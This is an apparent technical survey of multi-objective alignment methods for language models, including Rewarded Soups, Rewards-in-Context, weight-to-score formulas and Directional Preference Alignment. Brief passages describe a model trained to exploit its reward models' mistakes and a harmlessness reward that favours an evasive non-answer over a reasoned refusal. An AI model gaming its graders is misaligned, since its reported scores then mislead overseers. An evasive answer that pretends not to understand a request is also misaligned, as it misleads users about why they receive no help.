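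θ = w₁θ₁ + w₂θ₂.

With coefficients of 0.7 and 0.3, a parameter that equals 0.50 in the first model and 0.10 in the second becomes 0.38. The result is a single model of ordinary size, so generating text takes no more computation than usual. The prompt contains no numbers.

Such an average might not produce sensible text, because a network's output is not a linear function of its parameters. Rame and colleagues rely on a regularity called linear mode connectivity. In their version, the averaged model scores at least as well on each reward as the same average of the original models' scores. If one model scores 8 for helpfulness and the other 2, an equal blend should score 5 or more. They found this across text, image and control tasks, and proved that it holds approximately in a simplified setting where each reward is a quadratic function of the parameters. They attribute it to models fine-tuned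 from the same pretrained network staying close together. The regularity fails for networks trained from scratch.

Under the researchers' assumptions, some blend is optimal for any weighted sum of the rewards, but the theory doesn't imply that its coefficients equal the user's preference weights. They generally try several blends on validation examples and keep the best, although using the weights directly as coefficients also worked in an image-captioning test.

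Rame and colleagues also compared the fronts from Rewarded Soups with those from separate reinforcement learning runs, measuring the area between each front and an ideal point. A smaller area is better. On news summaries, the area was 0.367 for Rewarded Soups and 0.340 for the separate runs. On summaries of Reddit posts, it was 1.176 and 1.186. By this measure, averaging two models was about as good as training a separate model for each weight.

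### The original results

Yang and colleagues ran their experiments on Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters. One task was to answer users' questions from HH-RLHF, Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness dataset, which supplied 160,000 prompts with responses. The other was to summarise Reddit posts, using 14,900 posts and their summaries. They scored the answers with three public reward models, for harmlessness, helpfulness and humour, and the summaries with three others, two for human preference and one for faithfulness to the post.

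The researchers paired these measures in four ways: harmlessness against helpfulness, humour against helpfulness, and each preference measure against faithfulness. For each weight setting, they generated responses to 2,000 test prompts and plotted the average scores as one point. They used five settings per pair for separate reinforcement learning, and varied the weights in steps of 0.1 for Rewards-in-Context and Rewarded Soups. The Rewards-in-Context curve lay outside the other two on all four pairs. On the assistant tasks, separately trained models consistently beat Rewarded Soups, a less favourable result for model averaging than Rame and colleagues had found.

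The costs for the assistant task with two objectives were as follows.

| Method | Models trained | GPU hours |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning, five weight settings | 5 | 1,477.1 |
| Rewarded Soups | 2 | 622.7 |
| Rewards-in-Context, offline stage only | 1 | 54.0 |
| with one online round | 1 | 103.6 |
| with two online rounds | 1 | 153.2 |

Each online round added 49.6 hours, almost as much as the whole offline stage, although it had only a fifth as many training steps. Generating and scoring the 20,000 responses presumably took most of that time.

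The advantage was especially large on summaries, but there the methods started from different models. The original Llama 2 model already scored well on faithfulness, and ordinary fine-tuning on preferred summaries lowered that score. Both reinforcement learning methods started from the fine-tuned model, and their penalty discouraged large departures from it. Rewards-in-Context started from the original model, and Yang and colleagues suggest that its advantage came from keeping that model's strengths. If so, the comparison reflects the choice of starting model as much as the effect of putting scores in the prompt.

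For three objectives (harmlessness, helpfulness and humour), the researchers had the resources for only one reinforcement learning run on a blend of the rewards, with equal weights. At that setting, Rewards-in-Context had the most balanced scores of the methods compared. Over 13 settings, its front was also better than that of Rewarded Soups. Models with 1, 3 and 7 billion parameters all produced usable trade-offs between harmlessness and helpfulness, and the larger ones generally did better.

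A later comparison by Lee and colleagues was less favourable. They trained both adjustable methods on Llama 2 7B five times each, with the same reward models for the assistant objectives. Their assistant prompts came from BeaverTails, a set of about 30,000 examples. The average weighted sum in the table uses the weights the researchers requested.

| Trade-off | Hypervolume, Rewarded Soups | Hypervolume, Rewards-in-Context | Average weighted sum, Rewarded Soups | Average weighted sum, Rewards-in-Context |
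|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness and helpfulness | 8.79 | 6.60 | 0.98 | 0.83 |
| Humour and helpfulness | 5.54 | 4.55 | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| Summary quality and faithfulness | 0.92 | 1.32 | 0.33 | 0.33 |

Rewarded Soups did better than Rewards-in-Context on both assistant trade-offs. Rewards-in-Context still had the larger hypervolume on summaries, but it gave users no more of what they had requested than Rewarded Soups did. Lee and colleagues were promoting a competing method, and a smaller dataset probably hurts a method that learns from existing responses more than one that learns by trial and error. Even so, the original ranking doesn't hold for every dataset.

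The time saving over Rewarded Soups also disappeared. On newer GPUs, Lee and colleagues needed 18.5 hours for Rewarded Soups and 20.1 for Rewards-in-Context. Training one adjustable model still takes much less time than training a separate model for every weight, but whether it takes less time than training two models and averaging them depends on how efficient the reinforcement learning is.

### What the curves measure

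Yang and colleagues' curves establish both direction and spread, as the opening section uses those terms, which is more than the evidence for SteerLM does. As the weight on harmlessness rises, the average harmlessness score rises and helpfulness falls, and the two ends of the curves are far apart.

The curves do not measure calibration. Each point shows the user's weight and the model's achieved scores but not the target scores in the prompt, so a reader cannot tell whether a request for 4.0 produced 3.5 or 1.5. Yang and colleagues plotted requested against achieved scores in the earlier test with a single reward, where the two rose together, but not for the trade-offs.

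Average scores can also hide how a model reaches the middle of a curve. Suppose a full answer scores −1 for harmlessness and 1 for helpfulness, and a refusal scores the reverse. A model that refuses half of all prompts and fully answers the rest averages 0 on both scores, and so does a model that answers every prompt with moderate caution. The two models would share a point on the graph, although users would find them very different.

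Another limitation is that the same reward models labelled the training data and graded the output. These models are small, and their documentation pages on the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, *gpt2 large harmless reward model* and *gpt2 large helpful reward model*, give test accuracies of 73.7 and 72.6 per cent. Guessing which of two responses people preferred would give 50. A language model trained on their scores can learn their mistakes and then get higher grades for repeating them. The reinforcement learning methods had the same advantage, so it doesn't necessarily explain the ranking. But when Lee and colleagues regraded their models' responses with held-out reward models, the front of Rewards-in-Context fell well inside those of the methods trained with reinforcement learning.

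### When the requested scores are missing from the data

Brandfonbrener and colleagues give three conditions under which an agent trained on recorded outcomes will achieve the outcome it is asked for. The data must contain that outcome with reasonable probability from every starting point, the environment must be nearly deterministic, and the target must stay consistent as rewards arrive. Text generation easily meets the last two conditions, so only the first remains to be satisfied. Adding a token to a response has only one possible result, and the score arrives at the end, so the target never needs to change.

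By a rough calculation, the data contain very few responses that score high on both objectives. If the two normalised scores were independent and normally distributed, about 83 of 160,000 responses would exceed 2 on both, and fewer than one would exceed 3 on both. The real numbers are probably lower, because helpfulness and harmlessness tend to oppose each other. Yet the prompts in the online stage specify a score of about 4 on one objective and any score up to 4 on the other. Many of these score combinations have practically zero probability in the data. This probability is the α in the bound from the opening section, so the bound gives no useful guarantee for them.

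The condition also applies separately to each starting point, which here is a prompt. A dialogue dataset has only a response or two for most prompts, so the model has to learn from other prompts what a response with a different score would look like. Some targets are also unreachable for particular prompts. Yang and colleagues normalise scores over the whole dataset, so a helpfulness of 4.0 means the same level for a request to plan a wedding as for "What is the capital of France?" Even an excellent answer to the second may earn only a moderate score from a reward model that scores detailed answers higher.

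Whether a network can fill such gaps depends partly on how informative the lower scores are. Brandfonbrener and colleagues tested this with a simulated point that moves around a plane towards a goal at the centre. The training data came from random walks biased towards the top right. When the reward rose gradually as the point approached the goal, agents trained on recorded totals performed well. When a ring of penalties surrounded the goal, almost every recorded walk that reached the goal lost more in the ring than it gained inside, and the agents never learned to earn a positive total. By analogy, learning to give slightly more detail than the examples do may be easier for a language model than learning a rare kind of answer that resembles low-scoring ones.

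Extrapolation has limits even in favourable cases. *Reliable Conditioning of Behavioral Cloning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes control agents whose total reward closely followed the requested total up to about the highest in the data, then dropped sharply for higher requests. The severity of the drop depended on the quality of the data and the design of the network. Yang and colleagues saw no such drop in their single-reward test, but a target of 4 on two conflicting objectives is further beyond the data than a high target on one.

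Yang and colleagues found that the method failed in two tests where the objectives were positively correlated. One test used two reward models trained on very similar data, with a correlation of 0.60, and the other used the length and reading level of summaries, with a correlation of 0.35. Neither test produced a clear Pareto front. They suggest that the model learned the correlation, followed one score and ignored the other.

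A compatible explanation is that the training data contains few examples that score high on one reward and low on the other. With a correlation of 0.60 and normally distributed scores, about 1.7 responses in 1,000 are more than one standard deviation above average on the first score and more than one below on the second. If the scores were unrelated, there would be 25. This hardly matters for two near-copies of the same reward model, since no user would want to trade one against the other. It matters more for length and reading level, because someone could reasonably want a long summary in simple language. The test may also have understated the model's control over length, because Yang and colleagues generated only 48 tokens per summary.

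The online stage is meant to compensate for thin data, and an ablation that removed it suggests that it helps. On one assistant task and one summary task, offline training alone already gave a considerable front, and the online rounds moved it further out, as expected from the bound. In the earlier example, where responses high on both qualities made up 0.5 per cent of the data, raising their share to 5 per cent would reduce the largest possible error from 2 nats to 0.2. But the model generates the new examples. If it cannot produce a response that is both funny and useful even when the prompt requests one, there is no such response to relabel, and another round will mostly add examples of what it can already do.

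Yang and colleagues used online training for only two of their four trade-offs. They considered the offline results good enough for the other two, humour against helpfulness and the second preference measure against faithfulness. Offline training can therefore work without data near the front, at least when success means a better curve rather than an exact match to the target.

*ParetoHqD* (2025) addresses the same shortage by selecting a small set of high-quality responses for each preference direction and fine-tuning a separate model on each set. The models then generate the data for a second stage of training. Every trade-off has examples chosen for it, but the method gives up the single adjustable model.

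### Who may lower the harmlessness score

Users can lower the weight on harmlessness as well as raise it. In one example from Yang and colleagues, the user wants to get a job as a bank teller under a false identity. With no weight on harmlessness, the model lists the false documents needed. With equal weights, it gives ordinary advice about applying for a job, and with all the weight on harmlessness, it responds that it doesn't know what a fake identity is. The last reply is harmless, but it shows how a reward model for harmlessness can favour evasion over a plain refusal with a reason.

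Rewards-in-Context contributes to the problem by training the model on harmful responses, which developers who want a safe model usually try to keep out of the fine-tuning data. The model needs examples from the whole range of harmlessness scores, so training raises the probability of harmful responses after a prompt with a low score. Removing the worst responses before training would make the setting less dangerous but would also narrow its range.

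In their impact statement, Yang and colleagues warn that malicious users could set harmful target scores, a weakness they say all methods of this kind share. They propose "additional checks and filters" but do not specify them. Hiding the control in the user interface would not be enough, because the scores are ordinary text at the end of the prompt and anyone who knows the format could try typing them into a question. A provider would at least have to remove such text from users' messages and enforce a minimum harmlessness score outside the model.

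Zhang, Elgohary and colleagues (2024) propose a more specific arrangement in *Controllable Safety Alignment*, for a model that follows written safety rules. Only authorised people, such as safety experts at a video game company, may submit rules. The provider reviews the rules, changes them if necessary, and then sets up an interface in which they are fixed. Ordinary users get that interface and never have direct access to the adjustable model.

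The same arrangement could protect a numerical setting, but written rules can express distinctions that a single number cannot. In one example from Zhang and colleagues, a game developer allows graphic scenes of fighting but no severed limbs. With Rewards-in-Context, the developer could only lower the harmlessness score, which would make the model more likely both to write the battle scene and to help with the false identity.

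## How Rewards-in-Context converts weights into target scores

In Rewards-in-Context, a formula converts the user's weights into target scores, and the model receives the scores but not the weights. Because the formula is separate from the model, a developer can replace it without retraining. The same weights then produce different target scores, so the effect of a weight of 0.8 depends on the formula as well as the model.

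### Three formulas

Let L and H be the lowest and highest scores that the formula may request. It computes a position t between 0 and 1 for each objective and requests the score at that position:

target = L + t × (H − L).

Yang and colleagues compared three ways of computing t. The linear conversion uses the weight itself, so t = w. The other two are named after a parameter p, explained below. With p = 2, the formula divides each weight by the length of the weight vector, so tᵢ = wᵢ / √(w₁² + … + w_N²), where N is the number of objectives. With p = ∞, t is 1 for any weight of at least 1/N, and N × w for smaller weights. They used p = ∞ for their main results.

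If both scores range from −2 to 2, the conversions give these targets, with helpfulness first and humour second:

| Weights | Linear | p = 2 | p = ∞ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0, 0.0 | 2.0, −2.0 | 2.0, −2.0 | 2.0, −2.0 |
| 0.8, 0.2 | 1.2, −1.2 | 1.88, −1.03 | 2.0, −0.4 |
| 0.6, 0.4 | 0.4, −0.4 | 1.33, 0.22 | 2.0, 1.2 |
| 0.5, 0.5 | 0.0, 0.0 | 0.83, 0.83 | 2.0, 2.0 |

The conversions give the same target scores when one objective has all the weight, and differ most when the weights are equal. At equal weights, the linear conversion sets both targets to the average score, because the scores are normalised. With p = 2, both targets are 0.83, which is moderately ambitious. If the scores were independent and normally distributed, about 4 per cent of responses would exceed 0.83 on both objectives. With p = ∞, both targets are 2.0, and the data contain hardly any such responses, as calculated in the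 previous section.

With p = ∞, the helpfulness target is also the same for every helpfulness weight from 0.5 to 1.0. Raising the weight within that range only lowers the humour target, so any gain in helpfulness must come from asking for less humour.

With three objectives, p = ∞ can hide which of two objectives the user ranks first. Weights of 0.60, 0.35 and 0.05 give targets of 2.0, 2.0 and −1.4, and so do weights of 0.35, 0.60 and 0.05. Two users with different first priorities would therefore send the model the same prompt. The 13 settings in Yang and colleagues' three-objective test include no such pair.

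### The optimisation problem behind them

Yang and colleagues derive the formulas from an optimisation problem. Let Rᵢ be the target for objective i, and let φᵢ(Rᵢ) be the score that the model obtains when the prompt contains that target, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. The aim is to choose the targets that maximise the weighted sum of the obtained scores:

w₁φ₁(R₁) + … + w_Nφ_N(R_N).

With no other condition, the answer would be to request the maximum on everything. The problem therefore needs a limit on which combinations the model can achieve. Yang and colleagues call this limit the regularisation set. Writing tᵢ for φᵢ(Rᵢ), it contains the combinations for which

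(λ₁t₁)^p + … + (λ_Nt_N)^p ≤ 1.

Each λ is at least 1, and a larger λ lowers the best attainable score on its objective. For finite p, Yang and colleagues set every λ to 1, so the exponent p represents how severely the objectives conflict. With two objectives, the best equal scores are 0.71 each when p = 2 and 0.93 each when p = 10. As p grows, the set of attainable scores approaches a square, where both objectives can reach 1 at once.

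A further condition requires that an objective with a larger weight never gets a lower position than one with a smaller weight. This may rule out the best response for some users. If helpfulness is easy to achieve and humour is hard, the best response for someone who cares mainly about humour may still score higher for helpfulness.

For finite p above 1, and with every λ at 1, the solution is

tᵢ = wᵢ^(1/(p−1)) / [w₁^(p/(p−1)) + … + w_N^(p/(p−1))]^(1/p).

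Setting p = 2 gives the formula in the previous subsection. The last step is to find the target that produces each tᵢ, which requires knowing φ. Yang and colleagues assume that φ is a straight line from L to H.

The linear conversion does not solve this problem for any p above 1. Its positions always add up to 1, so they lie inside the set unless one objective has all the weight, and both scores can always be raised from inside the set.

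The p = ∞ formula does not quite solve the optimization problem either. The best point in a square is the corner, so the true solution is to request the maximum on every objective, whatever the weights. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that this would not adapt to the user, so they set λᵢ to 1/(N × wᵢ) for every weight below 1/N, which shrinks the square to a rectangle. At weights of 0.8 and 0.2, the rectangle limits humour to 0.4. The set was supposed to describe what the model can do, but it now depends on what the user wants, so the p = ∞ formula is better seen as a sensible rule of thumb than as an optimum.

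### Why p = 2 fits a quarter circle

For two objectives and p = 2, the outer edge of the set is a quarter circle with radius 1. The weighted sum w₁t₁ + w₂t₂ equals the length of the weight vector (w₁, w₂) times the length of the position vector (t₁, t₂) times the cosine of the angle between them. The user's weights fix the first length, and the second is 1 everywhere on the quarter circle, so the sum is largest when the angle is zero. The best point is therefore the weight vector divided by its length.

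At weights of 0.8 and 0.2, this point is (0.97, 0.24), with a weighted sum of 0.82. The linear conversion gives the target (0.8, 0.2), with a weighted sum of 0.68. The p = ∞ target, (1.0, 0.4), would have a weighted sum of 0.88, but it lies outside the circle.

Conversely, if obtained scores rise linearly with requested ones, the p = 2 requests trace a quarter circle as the weights change. These requests can all be optimal only if the front is that quarter circle.

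### When the front has another shape

Suppose the objectives conflict less than the circle implies, and the true front is t₁⁴ + t₂⁴ = 1. At weights of 0.8 and 0.2, setting p = 2 still gives a humour target of −1.03 on the scale from −2 to 2. A model that follows its targets would score lower on humour than it needs to, since it could reach 0.3 without losing any helpfulness.

If the front is a straight line between the extremes, the scores requested with p = 2 cannot be achieved. Dropping humour entirely would give the best weighted sum, but the prompt contains no instruction to do so. A model that fell short on both scores in the same proportion would end at (0.8, 0.2), which is the target the linear conversion would have set.

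The derivation does not cover fronts with dents, because the regularisation set never has a dent when p is above 1. *Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) addresses the limits of fixed weighted sums on such fronts with a reinforcement learning method that changes the weights during training. Converting weights to target scores can reach a dent, though not for the reason given in the derivation. In the carpet example from the opening section, both qualities range from 2 to 8. With weights of one third on helpfulness and two thirds on humour, the linear conversion gives targets of 4 and 6, which are the scores of answer E, the story with two cleaning steps. But answer C, the comic monologue, has a higher weighted sum, 6.0 against 5.3. A user who wants a balance may be happier with E, but one who meant the weights literally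 should get C.

### When scores do not rise in a straight line

The straight-line assumption can fail on its own, for example if obtained scores match requested ones up to 1.0 and then stop rising. Under p = 2, the helpfulness target passes 1.0 at a weight of about 0.53, so raising the weight further raises the requested helpfulness score but not the obtained one. The general solution accounts for this if the developer measures φ first. At weights of 0.8 and 0.2, the targets would then be 0.91 and −1.27 instead of 1.88 and −1.03.

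The optimization problem also assumes that each obtained score depends only on its own target. With a helpfulness target of 2.0, for example, the helpfulness score should be the same whether the humour target is −2.0 or 2.0. This is implausible for conflicting objectives near the Pareto front, where the model has to lower one score to raise the other.

If L and H are the lowest and highest scores in the data, a single outlier can distort the target scores. Suppose helpfulness runs from −2 to 2, except for one response that scores 10. The linear conversion then maps the weights onto a range of 12 points, so every weight above one third gives a helpfulness target higher than any other response's score. With equal weights and p = 2, the targets are 6.5 for helpfulness and 0.83 for humour.

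Yang and colleagues' range of about −4 to 4, taken from random draws, avoids this. But this range is the same for every objective, and not every reward model produces normally distributed scores. If normalised humour scores in the data ran only from −0.8 to 1.5, then under p = ∞ only weights between 0.20 and 0.34 would produce humour targets that occur in the data.

### A weight of zero requests the lowest score

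All three conversions turn a weight of zero into a request for the minimum score. But a zero weight means that the user does not care about a quality, not that they want as little of it as possible. Someone who puts all the weight on humour would presumably still accept a joke that contains useful advice.

The difference is serious for harmlessness. In the example about getting a bank job under a false identity, a weight of zero on harmlessness put a target of about −4 into the prompt. A zero weight means indifference to harm, but that target conditions the model to give one of the most harmful responses on the scale. A provider could reduce this problem by raising L for harmlessness. With a range from 0 to 4, a zero weight would set the target to average harmlessness.

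### The comparison of the three conversions

Yang and colleagues tested all three conversions on one assistant task and one summary task, and concluded that the method is robust to the choice of p. The fronts for p = 2 and p = ∞ were very similar, and both lay outside the front for the linear conversion.

The linear conversion does poorly because at equal weights it requests average scores on both objectives, and a model trained on scored responses produces typical responses with the requested scores. Requesting higher scores produces better responses. This evidence is useful for choosing a formula, but it concerns the quality of the responses rather than whether they match the weights.

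The similarity between p = 2 and p = ∞ is harder to interpret. On the range from −4 to 4, equal weights produce targets of about 1.7 each under p = 2 and 4.0 each under p = ∞. The two curves may coincide even though the points for a given weight lie at different places along them. In that case, the choice of p changes what a user gets for the same weights, and on a smoothly curved front at most one of the two results can be optimal for those weights. Alternatively, the points themselves may nearly coincide, which would mean that the model barely responds to a difference of more than two standard deviations in both targets. Neither case is evidence that the model follows weights precisely.

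De las Heras Molins and colleagues recommend rank correlation as a direct measure of control, but it would not show which conversion is best. All three put the requests in the same order, from mostly humour to mostly helpfulness, so a perfect model would score 1 with any of them. The same researchers measured a correlation of 0.91 for Rewards-in-Context on harmlessness and helpfulness, so the order was mostly right, but this figure does not indicate whether the responses were the best available at each weight. The average weighted sum at the stated weights, measured separately for each conversion, would indicate this.

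### How far the results can be from the targets

Yang and colleagues plotted requested against obtained scores only for a single reward, but a later replication provides indirect evidence for multiple rewards. Liu and colleagues trained Rewards-in-Context as a baseline, following the original implementation, and reported its scores at equal weights. If they kept the default conversion and the normalised scale, the requested score was about 4.0 for every objective.

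| Task | Scores obtained |
|---|---|
| Assistant, two objectives | harmlessness 0.34, helpfulness 2.00 |
| Assistant, three objectives | harmlessness 0.03, helpfulness 1.31, humour 0.65 |
| Summaries, two objectives | preference 1.35, faithfulness −0.21 |

On this reading, equal requests led to very unequal scores, and requesting the maximum faithfulness produced summaries slightly below the dataset's average. The optimisation problem does not require a request for 4.0 to produce 4.0, because φ rescales the obtained scores. But a user who set equal weights and expected balanced scores on the normalised scale would not get them. The figures cover only one setting of the weights, so they cannot show whether scores rise linearly.

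### Learning the conversion from data

In research on simulated robots, *Scaling Pareto-Efficient Decision Making Via Offline Multi-Objective RL* (2023) replaces the fixed formula with a linear regression. Each recorded run in its data includes the weights the robot was pursuing, so the regression can learn which scores usually go with which weights. The researchers had found that when two objectives conflict, a high target on one should come with a lower target on the other, because requesting the maximum on both takes the robot away from its training data. They fitted the regression only to expert runs because less skilled runs would have made the targets too low.

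The same paper plots the totals the agents obtained against the totals requested. The agents followed their targets closely within the range of the data and to some extent beyond it. But the plotted totals are weighted sums, so an excess in one objective could offset a shortfall in the other without the plot showing it. Unlike the model in Rewards-in-Context, the agents received the weights as well as the targets, which gives them some basis for setting priorities when they cannot meet every target.

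Ordinary text datasets contain no weights to learn from, but a developer could get a similar conversion from the scores alone. For each setting of the weights, take the 1 per cent of responses with the highest weighted sum, and use their average scores as the targets. Suppose the normalised scores follow a normal distribution and the weights are 0.8 and 0.2:

| Correlation between the scores | Helpfulness target | Humour target |
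|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 2.6 | −0.7 |
| 0 | 2.6 | 0.6 |
| 0.6 | 2.6 | 1.9 |

The humour target falls below average only when the scores conflict in the data. If the scores were unrelated, a zero weight on humour would give a target of 0, the average, instead of −4. By contrast, setting p = ∞ on the range from −4 to 4 gives targets of 4.0 and −0.8 whatever the correlation. But taking targets from the data would mean giving up the attempt to extrapolate, which is part of the reason for requesting a 4.0.

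Later text systems may still use simple formulas. In *UC-MOA*, Cheng, Cai and colleagues (2025) object that Rewards-in-Context relies on the model to interpret continuous numbers precisely, and they put a symbol in the prompt instead. But when a user supplies weights, their system first converts them into target scores, for example linearly over the range observed in training.

### Inferring the weights from the prompt

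A fixed conversion also does not depend on the user's request, so the same weights produce the same targets for a request for wedding jokes and a question about drug doses. Yang and colleagues left context-dependent conversions to future work. Preference Orchestrator, by Liu and colleagues, infers the weights from the prompt and writes them into it directly, without using target scores.

A small text encoder called XLM-RoBERTa predicts the weights. Its training examples come from pairs of responses in which people preferred one. Liu and colleagues score the preferred response on each objective, divide the scores by 0.1, and apply the softmax described in the opening section. The encoder learns to predict the resulting weights from the prompt alone. Its predictions replace randomly chosen preferences during the online stage. They also serve as the default when a user gives no weights. The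 encoder estimates what a question usually calls for, so two people who type the same question get the same default even if they want different things.

Dividing the scores by 0.1 makes the weights extreme. For example, scores of 1.3 and 1.1 become weights of 0.88 and 0.12. If the scores were standardised, independent and normally distributed, only about 2 per cent of responses would have both weights between 0.4 and 0.6, so the model would be trained on few examples of a balanced request.

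The method also assumes that a high score on an attribute means the attribute mattered to the person choosing. Suppose both responses in a pair score 2.0 for harmlessness, while the preferred one scores 0.5 for helpfulness and the other −1.0. On these scores, only the difference in helpfulness could explain the choice. But the softmax uses only the preferred response's scores, so it gives harmlessness nearly all the weight.

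At equal weights, the model nevertheless beat Rewards-in-Context on nine of ten average scores across four comparisons. In the assistant task with two objectives, it scored 0.57 for harmlessness and 2.10 for helpfulness, compared with 0.34 and 2.00 for Rewards-in-Context. It is unclear how much of the improvement came from the inferred weights, because the model also used weights instead of scores in its prompts. Liu and colleagues did not test a version with weights in the prompt and random preferences in the online stage.

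They also present a theorem to show that inferred weights are better than fixed ones. It concerns the gap between a model's performance and the best possible performance under the ideal weights for each prompt. The theorem proves that with fixed weights the gap is at least a certain size, and that with inferred weights it is at least an amount that shrinks as the training data grow. The second result allows a small gap but does not rule out a large one, so proving that inferred weights are better would require an upper limit on their gap.

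## Directional Preference Alignment: training on the weights themselves

In Directional Preference Alignment (DPA), the prompt contains the user's preference weights, and the same weights determine which responses the model trains on. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2024), a different team from the NVIDIA group behind HelpSteer, whose first author is also named Wang, introduced the method in *Arithmetic Control of LLMs for Diverse User Preferences*. They wanted to correct the tendency of models trained for helpfulness to give long answers even to users who would prefer short ones.

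### Preferences as directions

Wang and colleagues first trained a reward model, starting from the language model Mistral 7B. The training data came from HelpSteer and from UltraFeedback, in which GPT-4 rated four responses to each of 64,000 prompts. The reward model predicts ten ratings, each from 0 to 100. Of these, DPA uses HelpSteer's verbosity rating and averages four UltraFeedback ratings (instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness) into a single helpfulness score.

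A preference is a pair of weights (v₁, v₂) with v₁² + v₂² = 1. Geometrically, it is an arrow of length 1, or unit vector, and only its direction varies. The weights need not add up to one, and they can be negative. The score to maximise is

R = v₁ × helpfulness + v₂ × verbosity.

With weights of 0.8 and −0.6, an answer that scores 70 for helpfulness and 45 for verbosity gets a combined score R of 56 − 27 = 29. A longer answer that scores 75 and 60 gets 24. Doubling both weights would double every R and leave the ranking unchanged, so fixing the length of the weight vector gives each preference only one set of weights. Requiring the weights to add up to one would not work, because the components of (0.71, −0.71) add up to zero at any scale.

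The prompt opens by telling the model that it is a helpful assistant, then continues:

`Your response should maximize weighted rating = helpfulness*0.8 - verbosity*0.6`

RLHFlow's documentation for the released model shows the weights multiplied by 100 and rounded, so a direction of −15 degrees becomes `helpfulness*97 + verbosity*-26`. In the paper's only worked example, a model trained with DPO summarised *Romeo and Juliet* in 869 characters, and DPA with weights of 0.8 and −0.6 used 140.

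### The training loop

An ordinary fine-tuned model has never seen such a prompt, so it cannot supply useful candidates for the first round. Wang and colleagues therefore trained a SteerLM-style model on half of UltraFeedback and had it generate 80 responses to each prompt in the other half, using varied target scores. From the second round on, the loop was as follows:

1. Draw five directions at random for each prompt.
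2. With each direction in the prompt, generate 16 responses from the previous round's model.
3. Score the 16 responses, keep the one with the highest R and discard the rest.
4. Fine-tune on the kept responses with the usual SFT loss, leaving the direction in the prompt.

Wang and colleagues ran four rounds, each taking about 60 GPU hours. Every round restarted from the same fine-tuned checkpoint and switched to the other half of the prompts, so the model generating the candidates had not trained on those prompts. To limit forgetting, they included original UltraFeedback responses as about 15 per cent of the training data.

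They drew the directions evenly between 0 and −45 degrees, from (1, 0) to (0.71, −0.71), so verbosity never had a positive weight. Helpfulness and verbosity scores tend to rise together, so training for helpfulness already makes answers longer.

### What the selection step guarantees

The selection step keeps the response with the highest R in each group of 16, so if all 16 are poor, the training example is poor too.

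A calculation shows how strongly selection can shape the data. Suppose the candidates' scores are normally distributed with a correlation of 0.6, and the candidates do not depend on the direction at all. The best of 16 then has an R about 1.77 standard deviations above average. In standard deviations of each score, the kept responses differ from the average candidate by these amounts:

| Direction | Helpfulness | Verbosity |
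|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | +1.77 | +1.06 |
| (0.8, −0.6) | +1.19 | −0.33 |
| (0.71, −0.71) | +0.79 | −0.79 |

Even a model that ignored the weights would therefore produce training data that reflect them. In the first row, selecting for helpfulness alone raises verbosity by one standard deviation, which also supports the decision not to reward verbosity.

DPA generates a separate group of candidate responses for each direction. On average, turning the direction further against verbosity doesn't make the selected response more verbose, but it can for a single prompt. This could never happen if every direction shared the same candidates.

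### When the right answer stays the same

A model that follows the weights perfectly may still give the same answer when they change. Suppose a prompt has three candidate responses, scoring (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.75, 0.75) on two objectives, and the weights are w and 1 − w. The weighted sums are w, 1 − w and 0.75. The third response has the highest sum for every w between 0.25 and 0.75, so the model should give that response over half the range.

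Rank correlation can penalise this correct behaviour. At eleven settings from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1, the perfect model gives the second response three times, the third five times and the first three times. Of the 55 pairs of settings, 16 have identical outputs. If Kendall's tau counts those pairs as zero, the model scores 39/55, or 0.71. He and colleagues measured 0.78 for Rewards-in-Context, although it put six pairs in the wrong order.

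Averages over many prompts change more smoothly, because the best response switches at different weights for different prompts. If a model gives the same answer to a single prompt across different weights, a tester could check whether that answer is still the best one or the model has collapsed by generating many responses under different weights and seeing whether any scores higher than the model's answer at the weight being tested.

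### Responses that no weight selects

Suppose the third response gets worse. At (0.6, 0.6), it wins only for weights between 0.4 and 0.6. At (0.5, 0.5), it ties with the other two at equal weights and loses at all others. At (0.45, 0.45), it never wins, because one of the others always has a weighted sum of at least 0.5. Yet neither of them dominates it, so it lies in a dent in the Pareto front, like answer E in the carpet example.

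This is because a weighted sum changes at a constant rate along a straight line, so any point on the line between two responses has a weighted sum between theirs. A response in a dent lies below that line, so at least one of those two responses has a higher weighted sum, whatever the weights.

This limits every system that trains on the best weighted sum, including those that use reinforcement learning. In DPA, a response in a dent can enter the training data only when the better candidates happen to be missing from its group. Generating more candidates makes that less likely.

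*ParetoHqD* identifies a related weakness. At equal weights, responses scoring (0.9, 0.3) and (0.3, 0.9) have the same weighted sum, so training on both under one label teaches conflicting patterns. *ParetoHqD* instead draws a line from the point with the maximum score on every objective to a point set by the user's weights, and chooses the responses near the Pareto front that lie closest to this line. With scores from 0 to 1 and equal weights, the line is the diagonal, and the response at (0.45, 0.45) can be selected. The drawback is that the designer has to know the minimum and maximum scores.

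It is unclear how often dents matter in practice. *Metanetworks as Regulatory Operators* (2025), which trains networks to edit other networks, compares weighted sums with a search method that can reach dents. The two methods produced similar fronts when used to reduce bias in a classifier, but this was only one task and did not involve generating text.

### Results for helpfulness and verbosity

Wang and colleagues compared DPA with three models based on Mistral 7B: the fine-tuned checkpoint that DPA started from; their own SteerLM model; and Zephyr-β, which its developers had trained with DPO from the same checkpoint as DPA. They generated two responses for each combination of 2,000 UltraFeedback validation prompts and ten evenly spaced directions, then averaged the reward model's scores.

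DPA's curve Pareto-dominated all three from the first round, and each round improved on the last. The paper gives the averages only as a graph. Its axes, which cover all the systems, run from about 40 to 55 for verbosity and from about 62 to 80 for helpfulness, so DPA's spread was modest on a 100-point scale. Without values for each direction, readers cannot check whether rotating the direction by the same angle always changed the scores by the same amount.

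The ten test directions included intermediate ones as well as the extremes, but Wang and colleagues did not hold out any part of the range from training to test whether the model could generalize to it. (They print the last test direction as (0.71, 0.71), which is outside the training range, but a minus sign is probably missing.) If training used the same rounding as the released model, the range contains only about a hundred different pairs of weights. With five directions for each of some 32,000 prompts, each pair would have appeared more than a thousand times per round on average. The test therefore does little to show whether the model follows the arithmetic in its prompt or has learned how to respond to each familiar pair of numbers.

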